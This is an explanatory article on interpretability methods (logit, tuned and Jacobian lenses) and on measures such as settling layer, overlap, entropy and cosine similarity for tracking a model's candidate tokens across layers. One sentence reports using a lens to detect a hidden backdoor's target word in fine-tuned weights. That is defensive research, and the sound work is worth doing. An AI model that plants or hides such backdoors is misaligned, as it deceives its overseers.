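# How a Language Model's Leading Candidate Tokens Change Across Layers, and What the Changes Reveal

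## How candidate tokens are read from a model's middle layers

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from this distribution. The computation passes through dozens of layers. Researchers can take the model's internal state after any layer and decode it into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, as if the model produced its output from that layer. The k highest-ranked tokens in this distribution are the candidate tokens at that layer, and the sequence of candidate lists from the first layer to the last is a candidate trajectory. Depending on the input, one token may lead from an early layer, or several may trade places until the last few layers. Researchers study these trajectories to learn how a model arrives at its output,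 and some hope to use them to predict when the output will be wrong.

The main versions of the decoding step are the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. They often return different candidates from the same middle layer.

### From tokens to probabilities

GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which this work began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

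The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, never from later ones. A multilayer perceptron then transforms each vector separately. Neither part overwrites what was there. Layer ℓ computes an update F_ℓ and adds it to the vector h_ℓ:

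h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The running vector at each token position, which every layer reads and adds to, is the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying a token's row by the vector gives the token's score, or logit, which is high when the vector points in the row's direction. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5, 4 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Softmax preserves the order of the tokens, so the logits are enough to rank the candidates. The model runs this calculation at every position in the text, using the vector at each token to predict the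 next token.

### The logit lens

Since layers only add to the residual stream, the vector after layer 20 has the same length as the vector after layer 48, and nothing prevents anyone from multiplying it by W_U early. That is the logit lens:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The final vector is h_ℓ plus the updates of all the later layers, and the logit lens amounts to setting those updates to zero.

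The tokens read from a middle layer may be meaningless. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, which would make every middle reading gibberish. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), which introduced the method, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the vector, so leaving it unchanged is the easiest thing to learn, and a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. Training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. These are only tendencies, and Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to line up with W_U. An earlier layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows.

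The tendencies held well enough in GPT-2. nostalgebraist ran the largest version on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the leading token at every second layer. The early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register. The guesses then improved, and the distribution was often close to its final form long before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before the model converged on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens gave "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma, while the text had "billion". The model's final top token was usually near the top of the list by the middle layers, even when it did not yet lead.

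One exception was a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked high only in the very last layers. After publication, nostalgebraist revised one conclusion. The first plots suggested that the input token vanished from the residual stream after a single layer, but two readers proposed measuring distance from the input instead of the output. By that measure the change was much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. nostalgebraist cautioned in the post that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

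### The tuned lens

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other open models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, got poor results with it on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the leading candidate was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers, which nostalgebraist had almost never seen in GPT-2.

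They also found that the logit lens is biased even where it looks usable. They averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over a large body of text, both under the lens and in the model's real output. They then compared the two averages using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another (0 bits if they are identical). An unbiased lens would get the averages right even if its individual predictions were wrong. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two separate models, Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B. A token that climbs the candidate list from layer to layer may therefore be rising because the lens's bias is shrinking.

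Belrose and colleagues traced the trouble to two sources. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so that leaving their updates out hands the unembedding a kind of vector it never meets in normal use. And the statistics of the residual stream drift with depth: the pattern of which dimensions vary together changes more the further apart two layers stand. The tuned lens has a correction for each:

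tuned lens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = logit lens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average missing updates, and the matrix A_ℓ converts from the coordinates of layer ℓ to those of the last layer. Together they form an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant). Each layer has its own map, and the model's weights stay frozen. Training chooses A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true next token, training does not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model has missed. The maps for all layers train in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

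The resulting predictions had much lower bias and lower perplexity (less surprise at the actual text) than those of the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues then tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each one from the running model to see how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens picks up features the model uses. It doesn't show whether those features appear in the lens's output at the layer where the model arrives at its answer, since training rewards the lens for guessing the final output as early as possible.

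### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, answers a different question. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know which words a middle state disposes the model to produce, at this position or at any later one. Suppose someone nudges the vector at layer ℓ very slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and at the positions after it. The Jacobian is the matrix that records, for each number in the middle vector, how much each number in a final vector moves. On a single prompt it mixes what a direction generally does with what it happens to do there, so the lens uses an average:

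J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over source positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and a thousand prompts of ordinary text. Decoding then proceeds as before, with one extra multiplication:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) shows how the formula ranks tokens. Normalisation divides every logit by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order. The lens therefore ranks each token w by the inner product of h_ℓ with the direction J_ℓᵀΓᵀu_w, which is fixed for that token at that layer. Here u_w is the token's row of W_U, and Γ holds the normalisation's learned scaling factors. The candidates are the tokens with the largest inner products.

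These candidates aren't always guesses at the next token. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, and it ranked the next piece of the word, "edly", first only in the final layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

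Which of the three lenses does best depends on the test. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require the model to use a known intermediate concept without stating it, and the J-lens recovered that concept best on all six. The tuned lens did worst and tended to show the final answer instead. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's actual next token at every depth, while the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's weaker prediction a feature of the method. For a study of competing next-token candidates, it is a reason to use another lens, or at least to state that the J-lens list includes concepts as well as guesses at the next token.

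In an independent replication attempt on GPT-2, described in a forum post by a self-declared beginner, the J-lens performed worse than the logit lens. The author used 60 held-out prompts and recorded the rank each lens gave the model's own top token at each layer. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave that token a worse median rank at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and roughly 5 to 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. In GPT-2 medium, the lenses were nearly tied at one of 23 layers, with ranks of 221 and 220, and the J-lens was worse at the rest. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 changed little. Leaving the opening positions of each prompt out of the average cut its typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but it still didn't outperform the logit lens at any layer.

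Most of this agrees with the appendix by Gurnee and colleagues, who found the J-lens weakest at recovering the next token. The J-lens also did worse on tokens one to five places further ahead, which is harder to discount because its averaging over later positions ought to help there. Still, the test did not cover unspoken intermediate concepts, and it used GPT-2, the model family on which the logit lens does unusually well. Gurnee and colleagues also say they do not know how their findings scale with model size. The J-lens did better when Petrowitsch and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.5-4B, which is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 medium. They decoded the weight changes that a hidden backdoor leaves in a model, and the J-lens gave the backdoor's target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings.

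In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the J-lens as a linear approximation to the rest of the network and conclude that its average over future outputs consists mainly of short-range predictions of a few concepts. *U-Space* (2026) tests the J-lens against the R-Lens, which changes how the Jacobian is computed so that errors build up less, and gives cleaner readings of earlier layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens, which averages the Jacobian separately over clusters of similar states and gives less weight to clusters that decode into incoherent tokens.

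### Limits common to all the lenses

The lenses are still least reliable in the early layers. In roughly the first third of the network, Gurnee and colleagues found almost no agreement between any two of the three lenses on the leading token. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt. A plausible list of early candidates from a tuned lens may therefore carry hardly any information about the input. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or hold it in a form that the J-lens cannot decode.

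Rank can mislead too, because a lens may score well by returning common tokens. In the GPT-2 replication, keeping only the largest 1% of entries in the J-lens matrix made the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens came first across all 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces.

Every lens of this type returns single tokens, but many concepts have no token of their own. In an example from Gong and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B has to infer "black hole" to get to "event horizon". The J-lens shows only "black", at rank 8, which doesn't distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee".

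The most serious limit of reading tokens from a layer is that the model may not rely on them. Lincroft and colleagues note that later layers may overwrite the leading candidate of layer 10, and that information the model depends on may never reach the top of a list. Finding out what the model relies on requires an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies the state at one layer and position from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and placed it in a prompt about the Colosseum. The output changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The state therefore carried enough information to determine the answer, even though the logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third.

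### How the choice of lens moves the settling layer

Many claims about trajectories rest on the settling layer, the first layer from which the top token stays the same to the end. The choice of lens affects which layer that is. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) decoded 204,800 tokens of encyclopedic text at every layer of GPT-2 Small and recorded how often the leading candidate matched the actual next token.

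| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (before any layer) | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Both columns use the same twelve-layer model and the same text. Accuracy passes 10% at layer 2 with the tuned lens and at layer 6 with the logit lens. The gap is smaller in later layers, where accuracy passes 20% at layer 7 with the tuned lens and at layer 8 with the logit lens. The choice of lens should therefore matter most for tokens that settle early.

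That last step is an inference. Balogh scored candidates against the true next token; if he had scored them against the model's own final choice, the bottom row would read 100%. The correct token can also take the lead at one layer and lose it later. Under the tuned lens, it ranked first at some layer for 47% of tokens but was still first at the end for only 39%, so it lost its lead for about one token in twelve.

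Belrose and colleagues used each lens to compute the settling layer, which they call prediction depth, for questions from eleven multiple-choice tasks put to Pythia 12B. They then checked whether the questions that settle in later layers are also the ones whose answers the model fixed later in training. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks. With the logit lens, it was weaker on eight and negative on two. On QQP, a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The logit lens result alone would suggest that the QQP questions the model learned later tend to settle in earlier layers.

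## Measures of change in the candidates from layer to layer

A lens produces a ranked list of tokens for each layer of a forward pass. To compare thousands of forward passes, researchers reduce the lists from each one to a few numbers. Some of these measures depend only on which tokens the lists contain and in what order, while others depend on the tokens' probabilities or the angles between their vectors. Different measures can give very different results for the same forward pass, so it helps to apply them all to one example.

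Suppose a six-layer model reads "The capital of Australia is", and a lens returns the three leading candidates at each layer. The lists and the cosines in the last column are invented. Canberra is the right answer, and Sydney is a common wrong one.

| Layer | Top three candidates | Rank of Canberra | Overlap with previous layer | Cosine between this layer's leader and the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
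| 1 | the, a, in | below 3 | – | – |
| 2 | Sydney, the, Australia | below 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Sydney, Melbourne, Australia | below 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 (same token) |
| 4 | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 (same token) |
| 5 | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 (same token) |

### When the leading token settles

Number the layers from 1 to L, and let t_ℓ be the top token at layer ℓ. In symbols, the settling layer is

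settling layer = min{ ℓ : t_m = t_L for all m ≥ ℓ }

In the example it is 5. Sydney leads for three layers in a row, but that run doesn't count because Canberra displaces it.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) described the event behind this definition in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They looked for "saturation events", their term for updates from the multilayer perceptron that move the model's eventual top token into first place, where it stays until the last layer. In their illustration, one update moves "dog" from third place to first, past "cow" and "cat".

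Later papers differ in how they define the settling layer and which tokens they include, and this affects their averages. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) rescales the settling layer so that models of different depths are comparable. With layers numbered from 1, the settling depth is (ℓ − 1)/(L − 1), which gives 0.8 in the example. The paper counts anything from 0.75 upward as settling in the top quarter of the layers, and a token that takes the lead only at the last layer has a depth of 1. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) requires settling to happen before the last layer, so that same token has no settling layer. It also leaves out every token that settles after 85% of the depth, so that enough layers remain to study what happens next. Hu found a median settling depth of 0.87 in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from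 OpenAI, so the 85% filter would discard at least half of the tokens in that model. The deep-thinking ratio, a measure from work on step-by-step reasoning, instead counts the share of tokens still under revision in late layers.

The definition also refers to the model's top token, which the model always emits under greedy decoding. Under random sampling, the model may emit a lower-ranked token instead, and the settling layer then applies to a token the model did not emit.

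Lioubashevski and colleagues extended the definition down the list. Writing t_ℓ^(k) for the token in position k at layer ℓ:

k-th settling layer = min{ ℓ : t_m^(k) = t_L^(k) for all m ≥ ℓ }

In one of Lioubashevski and colleagues' GPT-2 XL examples, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. They stopped at k = 5, the largest k for which the k-th candidate settled before the end for at least 5% of input tokens in every model they studied. In the Australia example, the top three places settle at layers 5, 5 and 4. Melbourne is already third at layer 4, and Canberra and Sydney then swap places at layer 5, which settles first and second place together. Such ties affect tests of whether candidates settle in order of rank. Lioubashevski and colleagues used a strict version of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, that counts a tie as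 disagreement.

### Switches and ranks

The settling layer records when the last change of leader happened. The number of top-1 switches records how many changes there were:

switches = number of layers ℓ from 2 to L with t_ℓ ≠ t_(ℓ−1)

In the example, the leading candidate changes twice, from "the" to Sydney and then from Sydney to Canberra. *What do your logits know?* (2026) counts these changes in three models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. The leading answer switched more often between yes and no when the images were noisier and when the object being asked about was less salient.

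*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports a "decision flip rate", the percentage of top tokens at a given layer that differ from the model's final top token. Despite its name, this rate does not count changes from one layer to the next. If the Australia prompt were in the paper's data, it would count as a flip at each of layers 1 to 4, although its top token changes only twice.

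Both measures ignore everything below first place. To follow a token before it takes the lead, one can record its rank:

rank_ℓ(w) = 1 + number of tokens with a higher logit than w at layer ℓ

The usual choice for w is the model's final top token. Canberra enters the top three at layer 4, one layer before it settles. Gupta and colleagues set a rank threshold and record the earliest layer at which the final top token crosses it, to estimate the least computation the prediction needs. Because a token can cross the threshold, fall back and cross again, they also record the last crossing, and they found qualitatively similar results. For tasks with fixed answer options, they record the first layer at which the options fill the top of the list. On a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, this is the first layer whose top four candidates are those letters.

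*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines the output token's rank at each layer with two related measures. One is the cross-entropy, −log p_ℓ(w), where p_ℓ(w) is the probability the lens gives the output token w at layer ℓ. It changes whenever this probability does, even if the rank stays the same. The other is top-p presence, which is whether the token belongs to the smallest group of leading candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p, for instance 0.9. The group has one member when the distribution is sharply peaked and may have thousands when it is flat, so the rank a token needs to be included varies by layer.

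### Overlap between lists

Candidate overlap compares whole lists. If C_ℓ is the set of the k leading tokens at layer ℓ, the Jaccard index divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either:

overlap(ℓ, m) = |C_ℓ ∩ C_m| / |C_ℓ ∪ C_m|

Layers 1 and 2 in the example share only "the" out of five distinct tokens, which gives 0.2. Layers 2 and 3 share two tokens out of four, which gives 0.5. Some researchers divide the number of shared tokens by k instead of by the size of the union, which gives 0.67 for layers 2 and 3. Both versions are valid, but their results aren't comparable with each other.

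The comparison can be between adjacent layers, as in the table, or between each layer and the last. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares each layer with the last, using lists of ten candidates, to find out whether a model could stop computing early. In the example, the Jaccard overlaps of layers 1 to 5 with layer 6 are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0. Layer 4 therefore has the same candidates as layer 6, but it ranks the wrong city first.

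Hu also uses the Jaccard index, but to compare the tokens a model generates on different topics, such as films and machine learning. The values are between 0.07 and 0.13 for the two models Hu examined most closely, and they do not measure agreement between layers.

### Entropy and divergence

Two layers with the same ranked list may hold quite different probabilities. Shannon entropy measures how widely a layer's probability is spread:

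H_ℓ = − Σ_w p_ℓ(w) log₂ p_ℓ(w)

Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, and about 15.6 bits when all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens are equally likely. *TriLens* (2026) uses entropy as an input for detecting errors. It decodes each layer at three points (the attention output, the multilayer perceptron's output and the residual stream) and records the entropy at each, so a 32-layer model yields 96 numbers.

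Storing only the leading tokens can distort entropy. Hu keeps the top 256 at each layer and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This caps the entropy at 8 bits and makes a nearly flat distribution in an early layer look more concentrated than it is.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which token has which probability. Suppose that at layer 4 of the example Sydney has a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1, and that at layer 5 Sydney and Canberra swap probabilities. The leading candidate changes from Sydney to Canberra, but the entropy is 1.36 bits at both layers.

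A divergence does register an exchange of this kind, since it compares the two distributions token by token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Belrose and colleagues used to train the tuned lens, is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_w p(w) log₂( p(w) / q(w) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of p and q, and it grows without limit as q(w) approaches zero for a token that p considers likely. This is a problem when only each layer's top tokens are stored, because the missing probabilities have to be filled in. Hu computes the divergence from each layer to the last over the tokens in either layer's top 256, and assigns a probability of one in a billion to any token missing from one of the lists. A token that has a probability of 0.5 in a middle layer but is missing from the final list then adds about 14 bits. If its actual final probability were one in a million, using that value would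 add about 9.5 bits.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average. Its distance to the final layer is

JSD_ℓ = ½ KL(p_ℓ ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_L ‖ m), with m = ½(p_ℓ + p_L)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1 bit. It can compare any two distributions, so readers need to check which two a paper uses. Liu and colleagues compare the lens's output just before and just after a layer's multilayer perceptron, as a measure of how much of the model's stored knowledge that component adds. *SAHOO* (2026) compares the word frequencies of two complete responses.

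The size of the divergence between two layers doesn't show whether the leading token changed. With the invented probabilities above, the divergence between layers 4 and 5 is only about 0.008 bits, although Canberra replaces Sydney as the leading token. Suppose that at layer 6 Canberra rises to 0.9 while Sydney falls to 0.08 and Melbourne to 0.02. The ranking stays the same, but the divergence between layers 5 and 6 is about 0.15 bits, roughly 18 times as large. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, reports both top-1 agreement and KL divergence because agreement is easier to interpret but doesn't reflect large shifts in probability that leave the leading token unchanged.

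### Three uses of embedding similarity

None of the measures so far depends on what the tokens mean. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" and replacing it with "banana" both count as one switch. To tell such cases apart, one can use the tokens' vectors, since tokens with related meanings often have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

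Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. "Embedding similarity" may refer to any of three comparisons that use it.

The cosine similarity cos(u_(t_ℓ), u_(t_(ℓ+1))) compares the leading tokens of two consecutive layers, where u_w is token w's row of the unembedding matrix. It shows whether the new leading token is close in meaning to the old one. In the example, it is 0.1 when "Sydney" replaces "the" and 0.6 when "Canberra" replaces "Sydney".

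Comparing the candidates within one layer means averaging the cosine over every pair in the list:

spread_ℓ = average of cos(u_v, u_w) over all pairs v ≠ w in C_ℓ

A high value suggests that the candidates belong to one category, such as cities, and a low value suggests that the list mixes unrelated options. The average ignores the order of the candidates, so it is the same at layers 4 and 5 of the example for any choice of cosines between the three cities.

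Of the three comparisons, only the one between a layer's hidden state and a token's vector, cos(h_ℓ, u_w), is established practice. The other two compare candidate tokens with each other. They are natural ideas but have had little testing, and there is no agreed threshold above which two candidates count as similar.

The state-to-token comparison is established partly because it is so close to the logit lens. Leaving normalisation aside, a token's logit-lens score is the cosine between the state and the token's vector, multiplied by the lengths of both. The state's length is the same for every token, so the two rankings can differ only because token vectors differ in length. For example, if the state has length 1, a token with a vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5. A token with a vector of length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.4 scores 0.6, so it ranks higher under the logit lens despite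 its lower cosine.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used both methods and got similar results. They split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the state at the last piece came to resemble the whole word's input embedding, the vector that represents a token when it enters the model. They used input embeddings because they were studying the word the model had just read, not the model's prediction. In Llama2-7B, the closest embedding at layer 15 was the original word's more than 80% of the time.

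Many models have separate input and output matrices, so anyone reporting a cosine should say which matrix it comes from. Hu gives a reason not to rely too heavily on cosines between input embeddings. Hu linked every pair of tokens in Qwen3-8B whose input embeddings had a cosine above a set cutoff, then rotated each embedding about 8 degrees away from its linked neighbours. This removed 92% of the links, while a random rotation of the same size removed only 9%. The model remained fluent after the targeted rotation, and on the two prompts tested, its settling depths were indistinguishable from those after the random rotation.

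Several papers use the term "drift" or "driftance" for different measures, none of which is a similarity between candidates, so a result about one is not evidence about the others. *Beyond N-gram* (2026) measures semantic drift as the cosine between the output of an attention or multilayer-perceptron component and the input embedding of the token at that position. *D²HScore* (2025) uses the distance between averaged hidden states in adjacent layers, and *SAHOO* uses half of one minus the cosine between two complete responses. The driftance value in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) is the cosine between successive changes in the probability vector.

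### A correction that the similarity measures barely register

The most important step in the Australia example is from layer 4 to layer 5, where the leading candidate changes from a wrong answer to the right one. Yet overlap across that step is 1.0, and the similarity between the leaders is fairly high at 0.6. Overlap and similarity are much lower from layer 1 to layer 2, at 0.2 and 0.1, where the wrong city merely replaces a function word. Anyone who took high overlap and similarity as signs that the model had reached its final answer would have accepted Sydney at layer 4.

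Suppose instead that Canberra had led at layer 4 and Sydney had overtaken it at layer 5. Overlap, cosine and Jensen–Shannon divergence are symmetric, so their values would be the same as before, and the settling layer would still be 5. These measures show that two related candidates changed places late in the network, but not whether the change was a correction or an error, because that depends on a fact about Australia that isn't in any of the formulas.

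Real models also settle on wrong answers. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tests whether five small models can count repeated tokens. In the three that failed, the wrong number became the leading candidate at 85–93% of the network's depth and stayed there. In one case the model settled on "8" while the correct "10" remained among the top five candidates over the last layers. The membership and meaning of a top-5 list can therefore be stable while the wrong number ranks first.

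### Pitfalls of cosine similarity

A cosine of 0.6 would be high for random vectors in a space of many dimensions, which, as *SAHOO* notes, typically have a cosine near zero. But the vectors inside trained networks often crowd into a narrow cone, all sharing a large component in one direction, so even unrelated vectors have high cosines. For example, the two-dimensional vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

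Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, measured how much a shared mean raises cosines in image models. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, the average cosine between the states of different patches of an image was 0.686. After subtracting the mean state for each image, it fell to 0.005. These figures don't carry over to candidate tokens, but one can apply the same correction by subtracting the mean of the unembedding vectors before taking cosines. One can also report the average cosine between random pairs of tokens as a baseline.

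Such a baseline is especially important when comparing models. Hu linked tokens in six open models if their cosine similarity exceeded a cutoff, and tried a range of cutoffs. In gpt-oss-20B, more than 99% of the vocabulary formed one connected network at a cutoff of about 0.4. The Llama and Qwen models had much lower similarities, and their networks broke up at lower cutoffs. A cosine between two candidates that is ordinary in one model may therefore be exceptional in another.

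Two tokens can also be highly similar because they are variants of the same word. Vocabularies often contain a word several times, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. In Hu's networks, 26–42% of links joined tokens that differed only in case or surrounding whitespace. If the leader changes from "Canberra" to the same word with a leading space, the change counts as a switch and makes the settling layer later, even though the answer is the same. Three variants of one city's name can also fill a top-3 list and give it a high average similarity, which could be mistaken for agreement among three different candidates.

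Hu handles this by stripping whitespace, converting letters to lower case and merging the tokens that match. The same method works for candidate lists if one adds up the variants' probabilities before ranking the candidates again. However, lower-casing also merges words with different meanings, such as "Turkey" and "turkey" or "US" and "us".

Punctuation causes a related problem. In all six models, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the most links contained no letters or digits. Most were brackets, semicolons and quotation marks fused with line breaks. If several of these appear in an early list, its average similarity may be high even if the candidates share no meaning.

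### Answers of several tokens, and the choice of k

The example assumed that Canberra is a single token. If a tokenizer splits it into "Can" and "berra", the list at the first position shows only "Can", whose embedding is a poor measure of how close Canberra is to Sydney. The whole word has no row in either matrix, so no cosine can be computed for it.

A word split into several tokens has no row of its own in the unembedding matrix, so Kaplan and colleagues used the model itself as the decoder. They took the hidden state at the word's last token, inserted it into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word, and checked whether the model wrote out the whole word. With states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama2-7B, it did so for 64% of words. For 22.6% of words, no layer's state worked. The method identifies a word in the input, not the model's prediction of the next word.

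For answers the model is producing, Gupta and colleagues follow each token separately, so "New York City" has three trajectories. The model computes the second and third with the earlier tokens already in the text. If "York" settles early, that shows how easy it is to predict after "New", but is little evidence of when the model settled on the city. *TRACE* (2026) starts from a set of complete answers. It runs the model once per answer and scores each one at every layer, adjusting for length so that long answers can be compared fairly with short ones. This yields one trajectory per answer, but only for answers supplied in advance.

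List measures depend on k, the length of the list. The next table shows the adjacent overlaps in the Australia example for shorter lists.

| Step | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Layer 3 to 4 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Layer 4 to 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Layer 5 to 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The correction counts as a complete change when k = 1 but doesn't register when k = 2 or 3. The choice of k also affects published results. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) counts a layer's prediction as correct if its top three candidates include the final top token. By this measure, the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni reaches 40% in its middle layers. The figure would be the same or lower if the final token had to rank first.

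A longer list doesn't remove the problem, because its last places may go to tokens with almost equal probabilities. Wei and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20B the full set of logits at each layer stayed close to the final set, while the top-10 overlap fluctuated. They attribute this to tokens with similar logits crossing the boundary between tenth and eleventh place. In Qwen2-7B, by contrast, overlap rose in the later layers, but for most of the network the logits barely resembled the final ones, or even correlated negatively with them. The same top-10 overlap can therefore occur with very different distributions, and a study that reports overlap for a single k should at least show the probabilities on either side of the cutoff.

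## What observation shows about the usual course of the candidates

Most of what researchers know about how candidates change comes from running a model on ordinary text or test questions and recording the candidates a lens returns at each layer. These studies find that few of the earliest candidates remain at the output, but they differ on how the final token becomes the leading candidate. Some describe gradual refinement over many layers, while one describes a decision at a single layer.

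### How a token takes the lead

Geva and colleagues searched 2,000 samples of Wikipedia text for saturation events, the updates that put the token the model finally predicts in the lead for good. They used a 24-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model of Wikipedia articles. They found 1,579 events in GPT-2 and 1,184 in WikiLM, counting only those that a multilayer perceptron caused before the last layer. They also collected elimination events, in which an update moves the leading token down the list. In their example, the update that puts "dog" in the lead also drops "cow" from first place to fifth.

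A leader can fall because an update lowers its score, or because the update raises other tokens past it. To find out which happens, Geva and colleagues split each update into its parts. A perceptron's update is a weighted sum of thousands of fixed vectors:

update = Σ_i m_i v_i

The vectors v_i are part of the model's weights, and the coefficients m_i depend on the input. Leaving normalisation aside, each term multiplies the unnormalised probability of token w by exp(u_w · m_i v_i). The term raises this probability if the inner product is positive and lowers it if the inner product is negative.

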